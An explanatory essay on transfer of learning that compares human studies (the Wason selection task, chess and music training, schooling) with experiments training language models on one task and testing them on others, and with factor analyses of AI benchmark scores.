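*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and found that people answered correctly 19% of the time with abstract rules, 29% with everyday rules and 64% with rules about what people may or must do. These percentages count only the four most common card combinations, so the true success rates are probably somewhat lower.

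Part of the gap may arise because participants answer different questions in the two versions. In the bar version, they take the rule as given and look for people who might be breaking it, while in the abstract version they check whether the rule is true.

A more direct test of transfer gives the same person the familiar version first and the abstract one second. According to a psychology class handout from the University of Sussex, researchers have generally found no improvement, and most participants don't recognise that the two problems have the same form. Mathematical training helps somewhat, but in one study even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions.

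### Nine dimensions of distance

The radiation problem and the selection task are hard to place on a single scale from near to far transfer. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn* proposes a classification that separates what a person transfers (the first three rows below) from the circumstances in which they learn it and use it (the other six). The last column applies this classification to the students who memorised the army story.

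| Dimension | What varies | In the radiation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | From a fixed procedure to a general principle | A general strategy |
| Performance change | Whether people become faster, more accurate or try a new approach | A new approach |
| Memory demands | How much people must recall and recognise for themselves | High without a hint, lower with one |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Far: war to medicine |
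| Physical context | The place | Near: the same session |
| Temporal context | The time between learning and use | Near: minutes |
| Functional context | The purpose of the activity | Fairly near: a memory test, then a problem |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | Near: alone both times |
| Modality | The format, such as speech or writing | Near: writing both times |

The students struggled even though most of the circumstances favoured transfer. Using a principle from school in a job ten years later would be further transfer on almost every dimension. Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single number for how much far transfer people achieve.

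### Chess, music and memory training

Even so, there are enough experiments on one kind of far transfer to average their results. Many schools and companies have hoped that chess, music or memory exercises would make people better at thinking in general. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) found grounds for that hope, since chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, or 7 to 8 points on an IQ scale. To find out whether the training was responsible, Sala and Gobet combined experiments that taught children these skills and then tested them on other abilities and school subjects.

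The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold and use information for a short time. But the benefit depended on whether the control group was passive, meaning its members carried on as usual, or active, meaning they were given some other engaging activity.

| Training | Benefit over passive controls | Benefit over active controls |
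|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Chess had only one study with an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

Active controls shrink the effect because they account for the benefits of starting something new. Children who start chess lessons may enjoy the novelty, get extra attention and expect to do better. If the comparison group gets nothing, any gains from these influences count as effects of chess. If the comparison group takes up a different new game, both groups get these influences, so the difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of chess itself.

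Gobet and Sala later combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections and 0.00 after they kept only comparisons with active controls and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Near transfer did not disappear. In the 2017 analysis, for example, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control.

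Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group matters. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis that found the same benefit with active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala reject a similar finding by another team, partly because that team mixed near with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. They also point out that researchers use "active" loosely. In several studies from a laboratory in Padua that reported large benefits, the control group often just filled in questionnaires about their lives, which was unlikely to make them expect their thinking to improve.

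Gobet and Sala also found no real differences in far transfer between the kinds of training, once they allowed for chance. This may not contradict Barnett and Ceci's warning against a single number, although it seems to, because all of these programmes exercise one activity in order to raise general ability as a by-product. Their failure is only weak evidence against lessons that teach a widely useful principle and show people where it applies.

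### Schooling and statistical rules

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a field in which some researchers find hardly any transfer and others see it everywhere. The best evidence for the second view comes from teaching that is much longer or more explicit than a course of memory exercises.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised intelligence scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. Because brighter children tend to stay in school longer, the researchers used only studies designed to separate that tendency from the effect of school, such as comparisons of people who were pupils before and after a change in the law made them stay on. The gain is substantial, but some of it may not be far transfer, because schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic and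 many intelligence tests include both.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Brief training made people more likely to use the rule on everyday problems. In one experiment, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to run a survey about sport. Students called at the end of the course gave statistical answers to some of the questions more often than those called at the start. Nothing in the call reminded them of the course, so this was unprompted transfer to a different subject and setting.

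People can therefore transfer reasoning widely, at least when they learn a rule in general form and the rule fits many situations. Practicing one demanding activity leads to wide transfer much less reliably.

### Correlation between people and transfer within a person

These results can seem to contradict one of the best-known findings in psychology, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This finding is the main evidence for a common factor in human intelligence, and it might lead one to expect that training one ability would improve the rest.

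But a correlation compares different people, while transfer compares one person before and after learning. Suppose that each person's scores are the sum of a general level G and a skill specific to the test:

chess score = G + C

algebra score = G + A

If G, C and A are independent and vary equally between people, the correlation between the two scores is 0.5. If chess lessons then raise everyone's C by 20 points, their chess scores rise by 20 but their algebra scores don't change, so no transfer has occurred. The correlation is still 0.5.

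Transfer can also occur without correlation. Suppose two scores are uncorrelated across people, and a course in the first skill raises everyone's score on both by 10 points. The training has transferred to the second skill, but the correlation stays at zero because everyone's scores rose by the same amount.

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth rightly warned that two abilities might correlate because people were born with both, without either improving the other. They also thought that a lack of correlation ruled out transfer, but it does so only if people differ in how much they have practised and nothing else hides the effect.

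Chess is an example of the first case. Sala and Gobet think chess players score higher because people with high cognitive ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. The same distinction applies to correlations between AI models' benchmark scores.

### People and language models on the same problems

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models newly written logic problems and varied only what the problems were about. One kind was the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The premises "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays" don't imply that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept one of the same form that concludes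 that some students are professors.

Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common expectations about the world. On very simple inferences, such as which of two things is bigger, both did well and the content of the problem made little difference.

On the selection task, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. These models, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat sensitivity to content as proof that a system cannot reason, since people would fail by that standard too.

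Later models also show the effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of 14 models did better when logic agreed with intuition. A competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) had systems judge 960 syllogisms and lowered a system's score if believability swayed its judgments.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on 160 versions of the selection task. Every model did better on rules about what people must or must not do than on arbitrary rules. The table compares four of these models with the human results that Ragni and colleagues collected.

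| | Arbitrary or abstract rule | Rule about what people must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| People (184 experiments) | 19% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 18% |

The human and model figures come from different questions and scoring methods, so only large differences between them mean much. The two strongest models in the table had a gap of at least 30 points between the two kinds of rule, but they did far better on arbitrary rules than people usually do. Newer models have overtaken all four.

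Models and people may make similar errors for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the mistakes in human writing. Alternatively, models may learn to rely on believability because most of what people write is believable, much as people rely on it because most situations they meet are familiar.

### What to ask of a machine

Based on the human evidence, it is fair to expect a general system to show reliable near transfer and to apply a known solution to a distant problem after a hint that the solution is relevant. About three-quarters of Gick and Holyoak's students could use such a hint, but most failed the stricter requirement of spotting the connection without help. A model that fails a new benchmark unprompted but passes after a general hint is performing as most of those students did. The evidence doesn't support expecting training on one demanding skill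 to improve a model's performance on everything else, since decades of experiments have looked for this effect in people and not found it.

People's failures to transfer reasoning don't justify every failure by a model. People seldom lose track of which jacket a character is wearing, so their trouble with abstract cards doesn't excuse a model that does. The students had read about the fortress for only a few minutes, whereas a model trained on thousands of similar problems has had a much better chance to learn what they have in common. Someone may also reasonably want a machine to do better than people, for example because it will work unsupervised, but falling short of that standard would not show that it is less general than a person.

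People can pick up new tasks from very few examples, which is arguably their most impressive ability. Someone who has never seen a particular card game can often play it passably after watching a few rounds. Laboratory training studies don't count against this ability, because they measure what a few weeks of chess add to years of earlier learning. That addition can be close to zero even if the earlier learning, taken together, helps with almost every new task.

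But learning quickly from examples is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than to transfer from one named task to another, and it needs a different test, one that gives people and models the same examples. When Abe and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, gpt-oss-20b improved from 68% to 91% on rules about what people must do, but only from 40% to 50% on arbitrary rules. Some of the other models barely changed. ARC-AGI gives examples and has human results for comparison, so it bears on the objection much more directly.

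## Measuring transfer by training a model on one task and testing it on another

Researchers can measure transfer more cleanly in AI models than in people because they can start with identical copies of a model, whereas no two students start out the same. They can train one copy on maths and another on logic puzzles, then compare the results. These experiments directly test step 3 of the argument.

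### Relative transfer

Measuring transfer from task A to task B takes four steps:

1. Test the starting model on B.
2. Train a copy of it on A only, and test that copy on B.
3. Train another copy on B only, for about as long, and test that copy on B.
4. Divide the gain from training on A by the gain from training on B.

The result is the relative transfer from A to B:

relative transfer = (B after training on A − B at the start) / (B after training on B − B at the start)

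Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of scheduling problems. A copy trained on algebra solves 35%, and a copy trained on scheduling solves 50%. Relative transfer is (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5, so training on algebra helped half as much as training on scheduling. If the algebra copy had solved 14%, relative transfer would be −0.2, which is negative transfer.

Dividing the transfer gain by the gain from direct training matters because 5 points is an impressive gain on a test where direct training adds 6 points, but a trivial one where it adds 80. The ratio becomes unstable when direct training hardly helps, because the denominator is close to zero.

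*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports results for one of the company's own models, which has 24 billion weights. Training on maths alone raised its coding score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training on code alone raised it to 42.7%. Relative transfer from maths to code was therefore 15.6 / 20.0, or 0.78. Relative transfer from code to maths was 17.5 / 30.3, or 0.58.

### Choices that affect the result

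Researchers have to choose a training method, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model, so it can pull the model towards the methods used in those solutions. RL rewards the model's own correct attempts, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does some of the time.

The amount of transfer measured also depends on the starting model. Many experiments use a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, because it has the most left to learn. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained two versions of a model on code. The version that could already follow instructions improved on most tests in other areas, but the base version did not.

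The similarity between tasks A and B also matters. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of social task, two of which involved haggling over a price. Training on one of these two raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491, an example of near transfer and the largest gain between any two tasks. But training on one game can also lower the score on another that looks fairly similar. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid, slightly lowered a model's score on 2048, a game about sliding numbered tiles.

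Finally, the researchers have to keep B out of the training data. Removing copies of the test questions is easier than removing other problems that give direct practice for B. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that maths training also improved coding in models with 7 and 14 billion weights, but some coding problems are largely algebra or counting, so maths training is partly direct practice for the coding test. The same worry applies to training on puzzles that look like the ones in ARC-AGI.

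### Whether maths training improves other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model solely on maths, using about 47,000 problems. They trained one copy by SFT on a larger model's solutions and another by RL.

| Test (score in %) | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
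| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at maths. The RL copy also improved on every other test in the table, while the SFT copy improved at science and planning but got worse at the rest. One example suggests that the SFT copy got worse because it treated other tasks like maths problems. When Huan and colleagues asked it to write a resignation email, its reasoning wavered, with "Wait" and "Alternatively" scattered through it.

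Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same advantage for RL. They scored transfer with an index that divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain on maths. The index doesn't measure relative transfer, because they never trained a copy on the other tasks. It also exaggerates gains that start from a low score. The RL copy's rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on planning counts as a gain of about 500%, which is more than four-fifths of its total percentage gain on the four non-maths reasoning tests.

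The contrast between RL and SFT has held up in some later work. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained two Qwen models on identical data with each method and found a similar pattern. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many earlier comparisons used short training, uneven solutions or weak starting models, any of which could put SFT at a disadvantage.

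Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another unfair advantage for RL. Their RL copy made eight attempts at each maths question, whereas SFT usually gets one worked solution. RL raised the average score on 12 non-maths tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT did worse. But when SFT was given as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000 in all, it did as well as RL. It did better still when 10% of the attempts came from a larger model. The other 90% came from a model that had already been trained with RL, so SFT was partly imitating RL's results. Even so, a failure to transfer after SFT may only mean that the training data were too narrow.

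### Transfer into maths and out of it

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran the full procedure in four areas: maths, science, logic and puzzles. For each area, they used RL to train a copy of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows each copy's gain in percentage points, with relative transfer in brackets.

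| Training | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 (0.33) | 9.0 (0.12) | 3.8 (0.14) |
| Science | 20.8 (0.81) | 27.3 | 3.6 (0.05) | 2.3 (0.09) |
| Logic | 24.2 (0.94) | 13.4 (0.49) | 76.6 | 3.4 (0.13) |
| Puzzles | 18.2 (0.71) | 18.5 (0.68) | 12.8 (0.17) | 26.7 |

Each of the four kinds of training improved maths scores by about 20 points, but almost nothing improved logic or puzzle scores except practice on those tasks. Training on knights and knaves improved maths nearly as much as training on maths did, but maths training helped very little with knights and knaves. Small differences in the table aren't reliable, because the model copies' first recorded maths scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%.

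The order of training also affected whether transfer was positive or negative. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on maths lowered this to 25.4%. When maths came first and science second, the score was 40.8%.

Other experiments also found that maths is not an especially good source of transfer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, compared training in six areas, using the same amount for each. Training on questions about tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised them by 5.0. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, the opposite of Mistral's result. Those two studies used different models and data, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

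### Gains from answer format

A model can work out the right answer and still score zero because it didn't put the answer where the scoring software checks. Base models are especially prone to this, since nobody has trained them to answer questions in a set format. Training on maths with automatic scoring teaches a model to finish with a clear answer, and this can raise its score on every test that requires one, even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

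The science column in the table above is a likely case. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The copies began at about 10%, and the maths copy finished at 19.6%, still below guessing. Its 9-point gain is therefore very weak evidence that it improved at science.

Hou and colleagues' results have a similar oddity. On MMLU-Pro, a test that usually offers ten options, RL training on maths raised a model's score from 9.2% to 45.7%. A copy of the original model trained on a stronger model's maths solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing should score about 10%, so most of that copy's answers were probably missing or unreadable.

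The planning result in Huan and colleagues' table looks doubtful for the same reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same starting model on the same planning benchmark and reported a score of 54.3%, compared with Huan and colleagues' 10.7%. After RL on the same collection of maths problems, the two teams' copies of the model scored almost the same, 66.1% for Cheng, Huang and colleagues and 65.4% for Huan and colleagues. The measured improvement in planning was therefore either 12 points or 55, depending on how the team tested the model before training.

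A good check would be to train another copy on easy questions that use the same answer format but need little reasoning, as a counterpart to the active control groups in the chess studies. Yang, Wang and colleagues' logic copy is a rough substitute for such a control. It gained 24.2 points on the maths test without any maths practice, against 25.7 for the maths copy, so very little of the maths copy's gain may have been specific to maths. Knights-and-knaves puzzles require reasoning, though, so some of the 24.2 points could be genuine transfer.

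### The same maths problems in two model families

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The results often went in opposite directions.

| Test (score in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
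| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Coding contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The experiment shows that the amount of transfer from maths to planning depends on the model. It doesn't show that Qwen models in general transfer and Gemma models don't, because Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while the version of Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH500, so it had learned little that could transfer, and some of its losses are small enough to be noise.

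Transfer from maths to coding also varies between coding benchmarks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on maths problems alone and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On LiveCodeBench, the maths-only copy gained 5.9 points and the other copy gained 7.3. On CodeContests, they gained 2.6 and 9.2 points respectively.

### Why some training spreads and some does not

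Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that pre-training explains the uneven results in their table. Qwen's pre-training data may have included a great deal of maths but very little about knights and knaves, in which case almost any practice at reasoning might help the model use what it had learned about maths. They couldn't check this because they didn't have the data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the pre-training as well, using artificial problems that placed the same reasoning in different settings and varying how much of each setting the model had seen. RL reliably carried the reasoning into another setting only if pre-training had included at least a little of that setting. This is the best evidence for the pre-training explanation, although artificial problems are much tidier than real text.

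A related idea is that post-training draws out skills the model already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Before maths training, it solved 16% of the problems on a typical single attempt and 90% at least once. Afterwards, the figures were 33% and 83%. Training had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve, though some successes in 1,024 attempts may be luck, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the BoxNet task, however, training raised the single-attempt figure from 4% to 10% and the at-least-once figure from 34% to 51%.

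The model also used fewer different methods per question after training. Across 240 questions, the average number in 16 attempts fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search every time. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Those methods may have been new to the model, or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

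Cheng, Huang and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model of transfer. Let S be the methods that training favours most for a given problem, M the methods that would actually work on it, and π₀ the probability that the original model gives to a set of methods. In an idealised limit, the trained model picks a workable method with probability

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose a model uses algebra 20% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and memory 50%, and maths training makes it use only algebra and search, in the same ratio as before. On a problem that only algebra can solve, its chance of choosing a method that works rises from 20% to 20/50, or 40%. On a question that only memory can answer, that chance falls from 50% to zero. The same training therefore causes positive transfer to one problem and negative transfer to the other, even though the model has learned no new method. The proof relies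 on strong simplifying assumptions, but it shows that mixed results like those for Qwen and Gemma don't need a separate explanation for each test.

Training on one subject could also improve performance in another by strengthening habits useful in both, such as planning ahead and checking one's work. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) examines which coding problems improved after maths training and which maths problems improved after code training. It attributes the gains mainly to better planning and reflection, not to new knowledge or to maths topics in the coding problems.

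Habits learned in training can also do harm. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, taught a model to solve maths problems by writing and running code. When they took the tool away, its accuracy on a hard maths test was 34.1%, down from 54.3% before the training. The model kept writing programs and making up their output, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. Mixing ordinary written solutions into the training raised accuracy to 49.0%. This is hard to explain as lost mathematical knowledge, so the experiment separates habit from knowledge better than most.

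Still, a habit of checking isn't enough by itself to produce transfer. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested calculation, case listing, step-by-step simulation, factual recall and self-checking separately. SFT often greatly improved calculation or self-checking but left simulation and case listing worse than before training. RL kept the five skills more balanced.

### Shared structure inside a model

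Transfer between different kinds of reasoning would be surprising if they had nothing in common inside a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) looked for common structure in two models across 25 tasks. They copied hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it writes, from a run in which the model reasoned step by step into one in which it had to answer at once. Only some of the copied states led to the right answer.

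For each task, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell helpful states from unhelpful ones, and tested it on the other 24 tasks. In both models, the probes beat chance for 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. Their accuracy is more informative than that count. Given one helpful and one unhelpful state, guessing ranks them correctly 50% of the time. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B did so 84% of the time on its own task, 71% on another task of the same type and 65% on a task of a different type. Between arithmetic and other types, accuracy was only 55% to 63%.

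So the tasks do have something in common, but it may not be very useful. Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the correct answers to find a direction for shifting the model's hidden state on each question. Shifting the state this way raised Llama's accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions across a task and applied the average to every question, accuracy stayed at 46%. The probes also can't show that training on one task would improve another, because the study did not train the models themselves.

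### Sutskever's two students

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder discussed why models that do so well on tests still make basic mistakes. Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

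Sutskever's comparison mixes up practice and talent. The student who does very well after 100 hours, and who he says has "it", is probably a fast learner. Testing whether long practice transfers would require comparing the same student after 100 hours and again after 10,000. The training experiments make that kind of comparison, and their results suggest that specialized practice does carry over to other tasks. Training on maths gave Mistral's model 78% of the coding gain that training on coding did, which is far more transfer than psychologists have found from chess lessons. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, as with other models.

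The evidence supports Sutskever's claim better on the amount of practice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen for 200 rounds of 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. That is about 1.6 million attempted solutions, far more than any student needs, and Qwen still solved only a third of AIME problems on a typical attempt. Patel suggested that childhood might be equivalent to pre-training, but Sutskever replied that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data and still avoids mistakes that models make. He also argued that people learn maths and coding well even though evolution can't have prepared them for either, which suggests that people have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

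Negative transfer also supports his view. Huan and colleagues' SFT copy became much worse at following instructions after training on maths, which doesn't normally happen to people who study maths. However, none of these experiments gave people and models the same lessons and tests, so they can't show how much worse models are at transfer than people.

### From small open models to frontier models

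Most of these experiments used models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, because outside researchers can download and retrain them. The most capable models are very probably much larger, and their developers don't release the weights. A stronger model might transfer more because it has more skills to draw on, or seem to transfer less because its scores have less room to improve. Developers also train on many kinds of task at once. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six areas beat training on any single area on all six tests. Experiments that train on one kind of task may therefore understate how much a frontier model gains from its full training.

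Outsiders also don't know what a frontier model has practised, so they can't tell how much of its score, high or low, reflects transfer. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new RL tasks, and he suspects these teams take ideas from the tests they want their models to pass. The developer could measure transfer by leaving one kind of task out of training and then testing the model on it.

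## Reading correlations between benchmark scores

Outside researchers can't retrain a frontier model, but they can compare its published scores with those of many other models. Across models, scores on tasks such as maths, coding and planning are correlated, often strongly. A single general ability could explain these correlations, but they can also arise without one.

### How to extract a common factor

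Suppose five invented models take three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Planning | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 55% | −1.6 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 50% | −2.0 |
| C | 30% | 50% | 65% | 0.4 |
| D | 40% | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| E | 50% | 60% | 70% | 2.0 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, the simplest way to look for a common factor:

1. Put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the test with the most widely spread scores would dominate.
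2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 0.8 for maths and coding, 0.8 for maths and planning, and 0.7 for coding and planning.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The best weights are 0.59 for maths and 0.57 for each of the others, so the sum is close to a plain average.
4. Work out how much of the total variation this sum captures. Here it is 84%.

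Even random scores produce a first component of some size. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, which runs the same procedure on tables of random numbers, and keep only the components larger than chance would produce. Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it first sets aside the part of each score that is due to chance or specific to one test.

A large first factor means that a single number per model predicts most of how it compares with other models. It doesn't mean that any model is equally good at everything. If every model had scored 40 points lower on the planning test, the correlations would be the same, so a strong factor is compatible with very low generality.

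The result also depends on which models are in the table. Without A and B, the correlation between maths and each of the other tests falls to 0.5, and the correlation between coding and planning falls from 0.7 to −0.5. Three models are far too few for an analysis, but the same thing happens in larger samples, because the order of two models tends to be the same across tests when they are far apart in ability and to vary when they are close.

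### One factor or several

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human intelligence. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) explain that applying it to language models became feasible only once there were enough capable models to compare. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

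In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a much stronger general factor across 12 tests. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a maths test was most closely related to it. But a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, so they added a weaker second factor for knowledge, reading and writing. In their subtitle, they ask whether the general factor indicates intelligence or achievement. The same question applies to school exams, since pupils who have covered more of the syllabus do better in every subject, whether or not they are better at learning.

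According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, then used those numbers to predict the model's performance on other tasks.

More recent studies have found even larger first factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, tests and methods.

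### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that gives the score to expect from a model at any point on the scale. In simplified form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

where C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores themselves. A model whose index value equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If k is 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 but only 5% on one with a difficulty of 180.

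A score of 5% would be evidence of a special weakness on the easier benchmark, but not on the harder one, where the model's overall level predicts that score. However, the difficulty ratings come from AI models' results, not people's. If every model fails a puzzle that children can solve, the puzzle will be rated very hard on the index, and the failures will look normal.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scores 161 (90% confidence interval 159 to 164).

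Epoch has also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a coding test predicts how models rank in maths almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another coding test. Some pairs share as few as five models, which makes their individual correlations unreliable.

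Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, done to see what a single dimension leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive and fairly similar weights. The second component was only slightly larger than expected by chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

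### Why a strong factor need not be a general ability

The same essay describes two worlds that could produce the first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

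Suppose a company has one team for maths and another for coding, and each team raises the score on its own test by 10 points with every new model. The two scores will be perfectly correlated across the company's models, even if nothing the maths team does helps with coding. The correlation doesn't show that either skill improved the other, and the same is true of chess players' higher scores on cognitive tests.

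In its essay, Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training material for particular industries, though it accepts that this training might also transfer well. The retraining experiments on small models also support this view. Training on maths did little to improve performance on logic puzzles about knights and knaves, though it should have improved both if they relied on a single deep ability.

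Model size could also explain the correlations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), for example, comes in six versions, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On Epoch AI's index, the smallest scores 87 and the largest 119, and each version scores higher than the next smaller one. A factor analysis would count these as six data points in favour of a general factor, although they are closely related and differ mainly in size. A study of 156 models may therefore contain far fewer than 156 independent pieces of evidence.

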